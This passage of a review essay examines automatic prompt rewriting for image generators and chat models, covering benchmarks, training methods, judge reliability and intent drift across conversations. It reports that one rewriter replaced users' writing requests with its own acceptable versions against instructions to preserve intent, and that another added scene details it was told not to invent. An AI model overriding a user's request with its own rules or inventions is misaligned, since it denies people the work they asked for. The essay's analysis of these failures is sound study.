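The season implies bare branches but not snow, since many winters have none, and a gardener picturing a winter-flowering cherry would also object to "no blossoms". The rewriter added the snow even though its instructions included "Do not invent objects or scene details" and allowed it to return a prompt unchanged.

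### How much the rewrites helped

Abdulrahman and colleagues tested about 13,300 prompts from 13 benchmarks, generating one picture per prompt. Prompts in five of the benchmarks require inference, as the cherry tree prompt does, while those in the other eight only need more detail. A model checks each picture against a list of requirements for its prompt and marks each requirement as met or not. The table gives the average percentage of requirements met and the time per picture relative to the plain prompt.

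| Rewriter | Prompts needing inference (%) | Prompts needing detail (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 69.3 | 1.00× |
| 2 billion parameters | 39.5 | 69.5 | 1.06× |
| 8 billion parameters | 46.3 | 70.9 | 1.11× |
| 32 billion parameters | 50.8 | 72.1 | 1.64× |

The largest rewriter added 13.1 points on prompts that required the generator to infer something, but only 2.8 on other prompts. It raised the time per image from 4.3 seconds to about 7. The 8-billion-parameter version achieved two-thirds of the 13.1-point gain with a much smaller delay, and the smallest version was hardly worth running.

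A stricter measure is the share of pictures that meet every requirement. On the inference prompts, the 32-billion-parameter rewriter raised this share from 11.9% to 20.1%, so about four in five pictures still failed at least one requirement.

Rewriting also helps newer generators. SD3.5-Medium encodes prompts with T5, an older language model, whereas Qwen-Image-2.1 uses a modern one with eight billion parameters. That model presumably contains facts such as how trees look in winter, but a generator can still fail to draw what its language model contains. With rewriting, Qwen-Image-2.1's score on the inference prompts rose from 42.0% to 61.6%.

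### Training the rewriter's effect into the text encoder

Abdulrahman and colleagues then tried to get the benefit without running a rewriter. Their method, SUBTEXT, changes only the text encoder, the part that converts each token of the prompt into a vector. The rest of the generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using those vectors as a guide. If z is the half-finished picture, σ the amount of noise left and c the encoded prompt, one step is

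z_next = z + (σ_next − σ) · v(z, σ, c),

where v, the velocity, is the direction in which the generator changes the picture.

In training, the generator works on a picture from the plain prompt p. At every step, the researchers also compute the velocity that the rewrite p′ would have produced from the same half-finished picture, and adjust the encoder to shrink the difference:

L_vel = average of w · |v(z, σ, E(p)) − v(z, σ, E′(p′))|².

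E is the encoder in training, E′ is a slowly updated copy of it, and w is the weight given to each step. After enough examples, "a cherry tree in winter" should push the picture in roughly the same direction as the 41-word version.

This worked well for detail and poorly for inference. It kept 93% of the rewriter's gain on the first kind of prompt and 20% on the second. The researchers' explanation is that the encoder had nowhere to put new content, because each of its outputs belongs to a word the user typed. They therefore reserved 96 positions after the prompt, called slots, and trained them to reproduce the vectors of the words that the rewrite adds, such as "bare" and "branches." With M added tokens, each paired with its own slot, the extra term is

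L_set = (1/M) · Σ (1 − cos(slot, added token)).

The pairing is whichever one gives the lowest total, so the order of the words in the rewrite doesn't matter.

With the slots, SD3.5-Medium met 72.4% of requirements on the detail prompts, level with the rewriter, and 43.0% on the inference prompts. The slots thus kept all of the rewriter's gain on detail prompts and 41% of its gain on inference prompts, while adding 1% to the time per picture. On two newer generators, they kept 38% and 58% of the inference gain. The slots seem to hold content specific to each prompt. When the researchers swapped in slots from a different prompt, SD3.5-Medium's inference score fell 5.2 points below its score with no trained slots.

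SUBTEXT changes the problem of drift in two ways. The generator still receives the user's own words rather than a replacement for them, but there is no longer a rewrite to read. A developer using DALL-E 3 could find the unwanted snow in the revised prompt, whereas SUBTEXT would encode it somewhere in 96 vectors. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder also learns the rewriter's mistakes, and that a company relying on its rewriter for moderation would need another safeguard.

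### Learning to rewrite from pictures

Qwen3-VL-32B is a general model that followed instructions. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion parameters specifically to rewrite prompts for Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage 2.1.

To create the training data, a captioning model wrote short descriptions of 3.26 million images to imitate user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote several rewrites of each prompt, with reasoning to justify them. An automatic filter removed rewrites that lost information or changed the meaning. Professional annotators compared the pictures that the remaining rewrites produced and chose the best, which left 485,119 examples. The rewriter learned to imitate these examples, writing its reasoning before the new prompt.

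The reasoning in these examples is less informative than it looks, because Gemini received both the user's prompt and the finished rewrite and had to explain how one led to the other. The rewriter therefore learned from justifications written after the rewrites themselves. A sample in the instructions lists the user's core elements as a young woman, a brown hoodie, ski goggles and a red snowboard, then adds a black knit hat for the woman and pink frames for the goggles.

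The second stage was reinforcement learning. For each of about 50,000 new prompts, the rewriter produced eight rewrites and the generator drew a picture from each. A reward model, trained to judge pictures on 24 points such as counting, negation and facial expression, scored each picture against the *original* prompt. Training then made the rewriter more likely to produce rewrites that scored above the average for their group of eight. Using the original prompt for scoring discourages the rewriter from dropping details, because a picture that lacks something the user asked for should earn a lower reward.

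Accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points over the 24 categories. It improved in 20 of them, most in resemblance ("a lake shaped like a guitar"), impossible scenes and counting, and fell by less than a point in two. The paper does not make clear who or what scored the final pictures. If it was the reward model used to train the rewriter, other judges may not see some of the gain.

*PEvolve* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improves a written library of rewriting rules without changing any of the models. In each round, the rewriter rewrites each of 40 prompts four times, and a judge model scores the resulting pictures against the original prompts. Another model, the optimizer, examines each picture and compares the four attempts at each prompt to see which wording worked. It also looks for failures that recur across prompts, then proposes two to four changes to the rules.

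A rule based on a few pictures may not work for other prompts, so the optimizer tests each change on 20 new prompts it writes and revises the rule if the results are poor. The changed library then replaces the current one only if its validation score is above the average of the two best scores so far. This threshold is slightly below the best score because picture scores are noisy, and a lucky high score could otherwise block real improvements.

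| | Infographics | General objects | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 64.8 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Starting rules | 80.7 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| Learned rules | 88.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 |

Rewriting prompts without the learned rules produced most of the improvement, and the rules added 4 to 8 points. These rules mostly adapt prompts to the generator. When a prompt asks for an exact number of objects, the rules for Seedream 5.0 Pro describe the objects one by one, while those for Qwen-Image-2.0 divide them into small groups with subtotals. Neither set of rules changes how the user's request is interpreted. This is probably the safest kind of rewriting, since "three apples on the left and four on the right" still makes seven, although the user never asked for two groups.

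The infographic score is less reassuring because it averages five measures, and just over half of the learned rules' gain came from one of them, information richness. That measure, which rewards useful detail in the picture, rose from 59.4 to 80.5. Someone who wanted a simple chart might consider the added detail clutter.

### Safeguards against drift

A prompt rewriter can produce fluent text that describes an impossible picture. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a glass of water turned upside down," which a rewriter may turn into a description of water hanging in mid-air. The paper's system, FaithRewriter, finds such errors by generating images.

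A language model first rewrites the user's prompt, and a generator makes a draft image from the rewrite. A vision-language model compares the draft with the user's prompt, identifies any errors and the words that caused them, and corrects the rewrite. The generator then makes a new image from the corrected rewrite. The pair of rewrites becomes a training example only if the new image fixes the errors, keeps everything the user specified and introduces no new mistakes. Between 35% and 45% of candidate pairs pass.

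The final rewriter learns to prefer the corrected rewrite in each pair over the faulty one. Both are long and detailed, so it can't succeed by preferring longer rewrites. One test prompt described an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table." An ordinary rewrite led to a picture that included a coffee table, but FaithRewriter's did not.

The draft images exist only during training. In use, the rewriter receives only text, and no step checks whether it has misread a new prompt. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a check during use, which requires generating up to eight images per prompt. It generates an image, critiques it, edits the prompt and tries again, keeping the best image so far. Each edit builds on earlier ones, so small changes can add up to what the researchers call "semantic drift." They noticed a particular risk with fantastical prompts. Given "square red apples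 on a tree," a language model may rewrite the prompt to make the apples round, because real apples are.

Maestro first turns the original prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. Before it generates an image from a rewritten prompt, a language model checks the rewrite against every question and fixes whatever fails. For example, if a user asked for square apples and the rewrite made them round, the question "Are the apples square?" would catch the change.

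The same check is much worse at catching additions. One user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book with a motto painted in gold on the cover. Maestro's first rewrite put the book on a polished mahogany table, with dust motes in the light and an oak bookshelf behind it. One of Maestro's ten questions, whether the background is uncluttered and suits a studio, might catch the bookshelf, but none covers the table or the dust.

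A third safeguard is restraint. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026), a report on an open image generator, titles its discussion of the rewriter "A Translator, Not an Enhancer." Such a translator would clarify an unclear prompt and leave a clear one alone. PromptEnhancer's training examples follow nearly the opposite policy. The instructions for writing them call for rich adjectives, a full description of the scene, and a photographic style if the user hasn't named one. Under these instructions, a prompt for a cherry tree in winter becomes a request for a photograph, even if the user would have preferred a watercolor.

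### Whether careful rewriting can do harm

Rewriting can lower a generator's score, as several results from the other systems show. A rewriter that only clarifies may seem unable to do harm, because it leaves clear prompts alone and the generator would have had to guess at unclear ones anyway. The rewriter that Abdulrahman and colleagues used comes close to this, since it may return a prompt unchanged. With it, SD3.5-Medium's average score rose on 12 of the 13 benchmarks and fell by 0.3 points on the other.

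| Rewriting step | What the score measures | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B, in Liu and colleagues | Questions about the picture | −7.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0's built-in rewriter, on top of *PEvolve*'s starting rules | General objects | −3.0 |
| The same | Knowledge | −2.1 |
| *PromptEnhancer* | Interaction without contact | −0.9 |
| *PromptEnhancer* | Position of text in the picture | −0.7 |
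| *Boogu-Image-0.1*'s rewriter, fast model, Chinese prompts | Picture quality | −0.4 |

The last three are small enough to be noise. The LLaMA result is harder to dismiss, because two other judge models also scored its rewrites below the raw prompts, by 2.1 and 4.1 points. Liu and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that every rewriting method beat the raw prompt. A weak rewriter can evidently make results worse on difficult prompts.

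In the Qwen test, the prompts had already been through one competent rewriter. A second, built-in rewriter made the pictures worse on two of the three tasks and improved infographics by one point. A built-in rewriter may also worsen results for people who have already put the right details into a prompt, as people did when they tried to copy a picture with DALL-E 3.

The argument also assumes that the rewriter can detect when a prompt is unclear. "A cherry tree in winter" looks complete to someone who wants any such tree, but the prompt doesn't show whether this user cares about snow. If the rewriter clarifies the prompt, it has to choose whether to include snow, and the generator might by luck have chosen better from the original prompt. With a strong rewriter, careful rewriting seems to help on average and do little damage. The claim that it never does damage is too strong, and average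 scores can't support it because they hide the individual prompts that got worse.

### What a checklist misses

Most of these scores come from checklists. For the cherry tree, a checklist might contain "the image shows a cherry tree" and "the branches are bare," and the score is the share of statements that are true. This catches a rewrite that drops something, because the statements come from the user's prompt, not the rewrite. But a picture with a bare cherry tree, a red barn and two children on a sled would also get full marks. Abdulrahman and colleagues explicitly tell the judge not to penalize "extra objects" unless a requirement mentions them.

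Another weakness of checklists for implied content is that someone has to decide what the prompt implies. For one of their five inference benchmarks, Abdulrahman and colleagues had Gemini write the prompts and the expected outcomes. A second Gemini call then removed prompts that had several equally plausible pictures or other faults, leaving 52%. This filtering makes the scoring fair, but it also removes the prompts on which a rewriter is most likely to choose wrongly.

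The table compares how the six projects scored their pictures.

| Study | Test for unrequested additions | Human judges of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman and colleagues | Only for things the prompt forbids | None |
| *PromptEnhancer* | Only for things the prompt forbids | Unclear, though people chose the training rewrites |
| *PEvolve* | Only for things the prompt forbids | 400 comparisons of learned and starting rules |
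| Liu and colleagues | Only for things the prompt forbids | 62 people, including a comparison with raw prompts |
| Wan and colleagues | No separate measure | Three people, comparing Maestro with a rival system |
| *Boogu-Image-0.1* | No separate measure | Over 4,000 blind votes between nine models |

None of them measures additions directly. The closest test is a prompt that excludes something, such as a bowl of noodles with no scallions, which shows whether the system obeys a prohibition but not whether it adds other things the user didn't ask for.

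Human judges can penalize a picture for unwanted additions, such as a barn, but some studies left out the most useful comparison, between pictures made from rewritten prompts and pictures made from the user's own words. In PEvolve's comparison, people preferred the learned rewriting rules in 56% of pairs and the starting rules in 30%, but both sets of pictures came from rewritten prompts. Maestro's three respondents also compared two systems that rewrite.

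Liu and colleagues asked 62 participants to rank four pictures by how faithfully each matched the prompt. FaithRewriter's pictures had the best average rank, 1.41, and those made from the raw prompts had the worst, 3.55, which is good evidence for the method. But the participants also ranked pictures from the untrained LLaMA rewrites well above those from the raw prompts, at 2.63 against 3.65, although all three judge models had found that those rewrites met fewer of the requirements. This may be chance, since the study used only 60 samples. People who have only the prompt to compare a picture with may also judge a richer picture to be more faithful than it is.

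Boogu's rewriter also seems to favor embellishment. On a benchmark with Chinese prompts, turning it on raised the base model's creativity score by 8.1 points and its alignment with the prompt by 3.1. In blind voting, people also preferred the fast model with the rewriter to the same model without it. But a language model had written the prompts for invented users, so voters had no real user's intent to judge the images against.

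A better test would also count the details that the rewriter added. It would list everything the rewrite specifies, remove whatever the original prompt states or clearly implies, and count how many of the remaining items appear in the finished picture. For the cherry tree, "bare branches" and "no blossoms" would be removed, and the light snow, the snowy landscape and the gray sky would remain. People would disagree about some items, as the gardener would about the blossoms. But the count would show when a rewriter had scored well on the original checklist by adding thirty details of its own.

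## Rewriting unsuccessful prompts in real chats

Chat logs contain prompts from people who wanted the answers for themselves, and their next messages sometimes show that the answers disappointed them. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used such logs to test whether rewriting the prompts would have produced better answers.

The logs come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's chat models to people who agreed to share their transcripts. To find the disappointed users, Sarkar and colleagues used nine signs of dissatisfaction from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), such as pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 look for these signs, its labels agreed only moderately with those of human experts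 (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the signs are also weak evidence of a bad prompt, since a user who replies "revise it" may be working through drafts.

This left 4,927 conversations in the five most common categories, nearly four-fifths of them about software. From each one, Sarkar and colleagues took the prompt just before the user's complaint. They gave the rewriter that prompt and the earlier conversation, but not the complaint. It classified the prompt as needing no, some or heavy modification, named the aspects to improve and wrote a new version. If it added information, it had to list its assumptions and rate how plausible each one was. A generator then answered the new version, given the earlier conversation but not the original prompt.

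### How often the new answer won

GPT-4o compared each new answer with the logged one on a five-point scale. In the table, a win is either of the two scores that favored the new answer, and the remainder are ties.

| Rewriter | Generator | New answer won (%) | New answer lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.61 | 19.12 |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.63 | 56.74 |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.79 | 31.75 |
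| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.49 | 63.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 58.90 | 40.46 |

The two small models lost when they also wrote the answers but won when GPT-4o answered their rewrites. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a small model, perhaps one running on the user's device, may be good enough to rewrite prompts.

With GPT-4o in both roles, the win rate rose from 78.27% in shorter conversations to 82.97% in those of five or more turns. GPT-4o-mini's rose more, from 68.15% to 81.16%, while Ministral-3B's fell slightly. The researchers attribute the gains to longer histories, which give the rewriter more information about what the user wants.

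Some of GPT-4o's losses came from carrying out the prompt instead of rewriting it. Given a prompt that began "modify:" followed by some text, the rewriter modified the text. Other losses came from users trying to get around the model's safety rules.

### New answers from a newer model

The old answers date from April 2023 to May 2024. Across WildChat, GPT-3.5-Turbo handled about 76% of conversations and GPT-4 handled the rest. The new answers in the headline result come from GPT-4o, a later model, so a win could be due to the rewrite, the newer model or both. Sarkar and colleagues did not also have GPT-4o answer the users' original prompts, so the 79.61% figure does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

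Their own table shows that the generator matters. Switching it to GPT-4o raised the win rate by 22 points when Llama-3-8B rewrote the prompts and by 24 points when Ministral did. The rewriter matters too, since win rates with GPT-4o as the generator ranged from 58.90% to 79.61% depending on which model rewrote the prompts. But that range doesn't show whether good rewrites help or bad ones do harm. If GPT-4o would have won 80% of the time with the original prompts, its own rewrites added nothing and the small models' rewrites made its answers much worse. If it would have won 50% of the time, all three rewriters helped.

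The true baseline is probably well above 50%, because the study includes only old answers that seemed to disappoint someone. If the quality of an answer were pure luck and users complained about the worst third, a second answer from the same model to the same prompt would beat the one they complained about five times in six, or 83%. Quality isn't pure luck, so the real figure would be lower, but a retry alone should win more often than not.

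The improvement in longer conversations could also come from the generator. On MT-bench, a test with two-turn conversations, Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 0.90 points on the first turn and 1.22 on the second. If GPT-4o's lead grows in a similar way, its answers would win more often later in a conversation even without rewriting.

The study also did not test prompts that had worked. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in only about 9% of multi-turn conversations. Some of the other users may have been dissatisfied without saying so, but a rewriter applied to every prompt would mostly be handling conversations like theirs, and the study can't show how many good answers it would make worse.

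### The judge and the missing user

GPT-4o was judging its own answers, and Shi and colleagues warn that models tend to favor their own writing and longer responses. A less obvious problem is that the judge saw each answer below the prompt that produced it, so the rewrite appeared as if the user had typed it. If the rewrite asks for an itinerary for Cambridge, England, an answer that provides one looks excellent, even if the user meant a different Cambridge. The judge was told to work out the user's goals from the earlier conversation, but this helps only if that conversation makes the goals clear.

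Five of the researchers checked 100 of the comparisons. They often found it hard to choose, especially between two pieces of code that they could read but not run, and scored 23% of the pairs as equal. GPT-4o never scored a pair as equal, and it chose one of the two most extreme scores in 82% of cases. After the researchers removed the pairs that people scored as equal, agreement on the winner was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. They do not report how often the human judges preferred the new answer, which would have been more useful.

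The judge did not see the user's complaint, which was the best available evidence of what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the preferences that users expressed in such messages, then gave a judge the summary as a checklist. Without the checklist, the judge often failed to favor answers written to satisfy those preferences. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) uses more direct evidence, users' unspoken thoughts about why a reply was unsatisfactory. Either source would have made it easier to tell whether an answer was better or only longer.

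### Whether the rewrites kept the intent

Sarkar and colleagues also had the annotators rate, separately from the answers, how well each rewrite kept the intent of the original prompt. The annotators scored rewrites from the same 100 conversations on a scale of 1 (a different intent) to 3 (exactly the same intent), and the researchers averaged two ratings for each rewrite. 74% of the rewrites scored 2.5 or 3, which the researchers call strong preservation. Another 21% scored 2 (somewhat the same intent), and 5% scored lower.

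The researchers describe the rewrites as "overwhelmingly intent-preserving," which is generous. A score of 2.5 means one of the two annotators thought the rewrite only somewhat preserved the intent. The annotators identified possible assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations, so at least 48 rewrites must have counted as strongly faithful despite containing one. Like the annotators in the study of linguistic bias, these annotators could not tell whether the user would have settled an open question differently.

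Their low ratings are more informative than the average. In software conversations, rewrites that scored 2 or less had often tried to improve "specificity" or "goal articulation" (spelling out what the user was trying to do). Most rewrites that kept the intent had only reorganized the prompt or made it more concise. In Kotte's search experiment, rewriting similarly did more harm when the instructions invited the rewriter to add context.

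Most of the low ratings came from writing requests, mainly for explicit or inappropriate material. The rewriter applied its own content rules and produced a more acceptable prompt, often with a completely different purpose. One assumption it listed was that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate." DALL-E 3's rewriter made similar substitutions because OpenAI had instructed it to, but Sarkar and colleagues had instructed theirs to preserve the user's intent.

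The writing requests made up under 8% of all the conversations but produced most of the 26 low ratings in a sample of 100. The sample therefore probably contained an unusually large share of them, so the figure for the whole collection could be higher than 74%.

Annotators considered the assumptions very plausible in 65% of the conversations that had any. The researchers found no clear relationship between plausibility and a better answer, though with so few conversations and a coarse scale, they could easily have missed a modest one. Two of the assumptions behind losing answers were that the user had the 2016 version of Excel and wanted results in a pandas DataFrame, a table format for the programming language Python. Either assumption would be right for many users but could still be wrong for the person asking.

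Sarkar and colleagues conclude that, early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing. By contrast, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tests a rewriter whose output replaces the whole conversation history and whose instructions include "Do NOT suggest asking the user for clarification."

### Letting the user edit the rewrite

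Showing assumptions to the user before generating anything is a way to check them with less work. Abhishek, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed such a feature in *EnhanceMyPrompt*, a button for Microsoft's chat assistant Copilot, where 71% of the queries they sampled had fewer than ten words. A small model expands the query into a longer draft, with assumed details in brackets and alternatives the user can choose from. At the highest of four levels of detail, "Create an image of rhino playing football" becomes a request for a <photo-realistic> image in <bright colors> of a rhinoceros wearing a <red jersey> in a <football stadium>.

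The brackets serve the same purpose as Sarkar and colleagues' list of assumptions, except that the user can correct them. Each correction adds information about the user's intent that was missing from the original prompt. The format still influences the user a little. Choosing another option changes the jersey, but a user who wanted an ordinary rhino has to delete the clothing from the sentence.

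Abhishek and colleagues trained small models on drafts written by GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored the results. The table shows the average draft quality on Copilot queries, on a four-point scale, and the average improvement over the answer to the original query.

| Model that wrote the draft | Draft quality | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.83 | +0.12 |
| Phi-3-Mini, trained for the task | 2.82 | +0.11 |
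| Llama-3, not trained for the task | 2.82 | −0.08 |

Llama-3's rewritten prompts looked as good to the judge as Phi-3's, but they made the answers worse. A judge's opinion of a prompt is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the answers it will produce.

For the best models, 60% to 70% of drafts went through unchanged. This could mean that the guesses were right or that nobody checked them closely. The researchers describe the editor as a "user/agent," so a model may have made many of the edits. They ran a study with ten users to design the measures, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong guess.

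In a separate test on longer conversations, the drafts anticipated something the user would ask for within the next three turns about 23% of the time. Saving those turns is a benefit, but some later requests probably arise only because the user has seen the first answer, and a draft can't reliably predict those.

### Training a rewriter on task results

A rewriter can also learn from whether its rewrites lead to right answers. Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, trained their Task-Aware Prompt Rewriter by reinforcement learning with the reward

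R = αT(y, y*) + βQ(p̃).

T measures how well the generator's answer y matches the correct answer y*. Q is a language model's rating of the rewrite p̃, which should keep the meaning of the original instruction and improve its wording. T and Q have equal weight.

In this study, the same generator, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answers with and without the rewrite, a comparison that Sarkar and colleagues lacked. The table shows its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rewriter is Phi-4-mini, tested before and after training.

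| Prompt | Natural Questions (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.30 | 82.38 |
| General instruction rewritten, before training | 48.80 | 11.91 |
| General instruction rewritten, after training | 59.20 | 83.60 |
| Each question rewritten, before training | 49.70 | 83.00 |
| Each question rewritten, after training | 53.95 | 77.60 |

In the second and third rows, the rewriter changed only one general instruction per dataset, such as "Answer the question." For GSM8K, the instruction was the single word "SOLUTION," and the untrained rewriter turned it into a request for a Python function that adds up even numbers, which explains the 11.91%. Training fixed this, but the trained rewriter improved on the original instructions by only 2.9 and 1.2 points. Each gain comes from one training run and a test on 1,000 questions, so the smaller one could easily be chance.

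Training did not reliably prevent drift either, although Q was supposed to discourage it. After one training run, the rewriter replaced an instruction to summarize news articles with a request for a family-friendly joke, and the generator produced jokes for every article.

A chat assistant would have to rewrite each message separately, which is closer to the last two rows. Savolainen and colleagues tried nine versions of this, with three different rewriters, and all nine lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, although the generator's input was also meant to preserve the original. They suspect the rewrites lost information and think a more capable rewriter might do better. But *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from rewriting individual questions that need long answers, using a rewriter trained on automatic scores of those answers.

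Training of this kind works best when someone can supply a correct answer, y*, to compare with, as for a trivia question. A request for a quiet weekend has no correct answer, so the reward has to come from a judge's overall opinion of the response.

### How one score can hide a lost requirement

An answer can be judged favorably overall even when it misses something the user needed. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) tested this with 30 tasks in travel, business and technical writing. Each full prompt specified eight dimensions, including purpose, audience, place, method and quantity. Peng removed one dimension at a time, gave the shortened prompts to up to six models, and compared their responses with the full prompt. A response could therefore lack something that the imagined user wanted but the shortened prompt didn't mention.

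A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. It then scored each dimension as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the response matched the full prompt, and these combine into

F = Σ wᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the score for one dimension and wᵢ is its weight. Among the Chinese responses, 25.7% received a perfect 5 overall but had an F below 0.8. Among the English ones, 58.6% did. In one technical task, a response received full marks overall and 0 for its audience.

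The judge apparently gave the overall score before it received the full prompt, so it may have had no indication that anything was missing. This makes the result less surprising, but the test more like a real chat. GPT-4o had much the same limitation when it judged Sarkar and colleagues' answers.

Two people then rated 25 of the responses with a perfect overall score and a low F. Their average score was 3.12, while the judge had given all of them 5. Peng takes the difference as confirmation that these responses had real defects. But the same people gave only 3.90 to responses that the judge had rated highly on both measures, so they were stricter in general. The part of the gap associated with lost requirements is closer to 0.8 points than to 1.9. The two raters also hardly agreed on overall scores. Peng discloses a commercial interest as a co-founder of a company that develops tools for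 writing structured prompts.

Regardless of those ratings, any average, including F, can be high even when one score is zero, so the scores for each dimension have to be kept separate. If all eight dimensions have equal weight and a response gets seven right but misses the audience completely, F is 0.875, which is above Peng's threshold.

The same applies to the intent ratings of rewrites. An annotator might give the rewrite "Plan a two-day itinerary for Cambridge, covering the main attractions" 2 out of 3 overall, for somewhat keeping the intent. Scoring it item by item would show that it keeps the city, loosens "weekend" to any two days and drops "quiet". Like the checklists for pictures, the list would also need a line for additions, here the main attractions.

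## Restating a request that changes during a conversation

In a longer chat, users often change their minds, and a rewriter has to work out which of their earlier requirements still apply. Suppose someone asks for a quiet weekend in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a hotel under $200 a night and a visit to an art museum. The assistant picks a hotel next to the museum. The user then adds a requirement ("My sister is coming, so we need two beds"), changes another ("We can go up to $250") and withdraws a third ("Let's skip the museum").

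| Correct restatement | Faulty restatement |
|---|---|
| "Plan a quiet weekend for two in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a two-bed hotel room for up to $250 a night." | "Plan a quiet weekend for two in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a two-bed hotel room for up to $250 a night, with a visit to an art museum." |

The faulty version handles two of the three changes correctly and reads just as well. But it keeps the museum, which is drift even though the user once asked for it. The hotel is a less obvious leftover. The user never asked for that particular hotel, and the assistant's reason for choosing it no longer applies.

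### Complete requests given in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested an easier case, in which users reveal a request bit by bit but never change it. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each one into pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the numbers one message at a time. Fifteen models received each instruction whole, in pieces over several messages, and as a single message listing all the pieces.

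Models scored 95% as well on the joined pieces as on the original instructions, so splitting had lost little information. When the pieces came over several messages, scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instructions, even though models often got several attempts and the simulation ended as soon as one was right. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on an instruction were only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their own wrong answers.

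Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also tested conversations in which the user changes their mind. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99% to 80.5% when the user revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, twice each. Two revisions alone lowered accuracy by only two points, while two switches lowered it by 11.5.

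### Adding requirements that no longer apply

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, focus on requirements that the user replaces or withdraws. They use "intent drift" only for cases where old requirements keep influencing an answer, a narrower meaning than drift in general.

Their benchmark, INTENTFLUX, starts with tasks that already have a grader, such as writing a function that passes certain tests. They break each task into a set of small goals, G, and plan a conversation that changes the set in three ways:

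- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

A language model plays the user. It might ask for one programming language and later replace it with another, or add a constraint and then withdraw it, but it never restates the final request. The edits always end at the goals of the original task, so the original grader still works. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade.

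On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.419 and then to 0.384 as the average number of replaced or withdrawn items per conversation rose from 1.6 in the easiest version to 4.7 in the hardest. The effect varied widely by task. The score fell from 0.582 to 0.273 on one set of programming problems but rose slightly on a test of choosing software commands.

The hardest conversations were also much longer, at 37 turns against 13. To check whether length explained the loss, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.5-122B, the whole task in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to its 0.778 with a single message. It scored 0.469 in conversations of the same length in which the request changed. Length therefore explains little of the average loss. School mathematics is an exception, because the model scored 0.667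 in the long conversations whether or not the request changed, against 0.952 with a single message.

The table shows the share of 125 tasks on which each of eight models earned full marks. The tasks include captions and summaries, which receive partial credit and seldom earn full marks. A model that earned full marks on only the 83 pass-or-fail tasks would score 0.664.

| Model | Single message | Fewest changes | Most changes |
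|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

With the most changes, every model lost between 58% and 70% of its fully correct answers.

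### Keeping a current list of requirements

Zhang and colleagues also built STATEFORGE, which works out what the user currently wants before the generator answers.

1. After each user message, a language model called the tracker updates a list of active requirements. It adds new ones, substitutes changed ones and deletes withdrawn ones.
2. The list separates what the user stated from conclusions that follow from it. When the tracker deletes a requirement, it also deletes the conclusions that depend on it. In the Cambridge example, removing the museum would also remove the hotel next to it.
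3. STATEFORGE inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the newest message, so the generator has both the list and the full history.
4. A second tracker records the required output format. If the answer breaks that format, a final check can make the generator try again.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty.

| What the generator received | Mean score |
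|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation shortened by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
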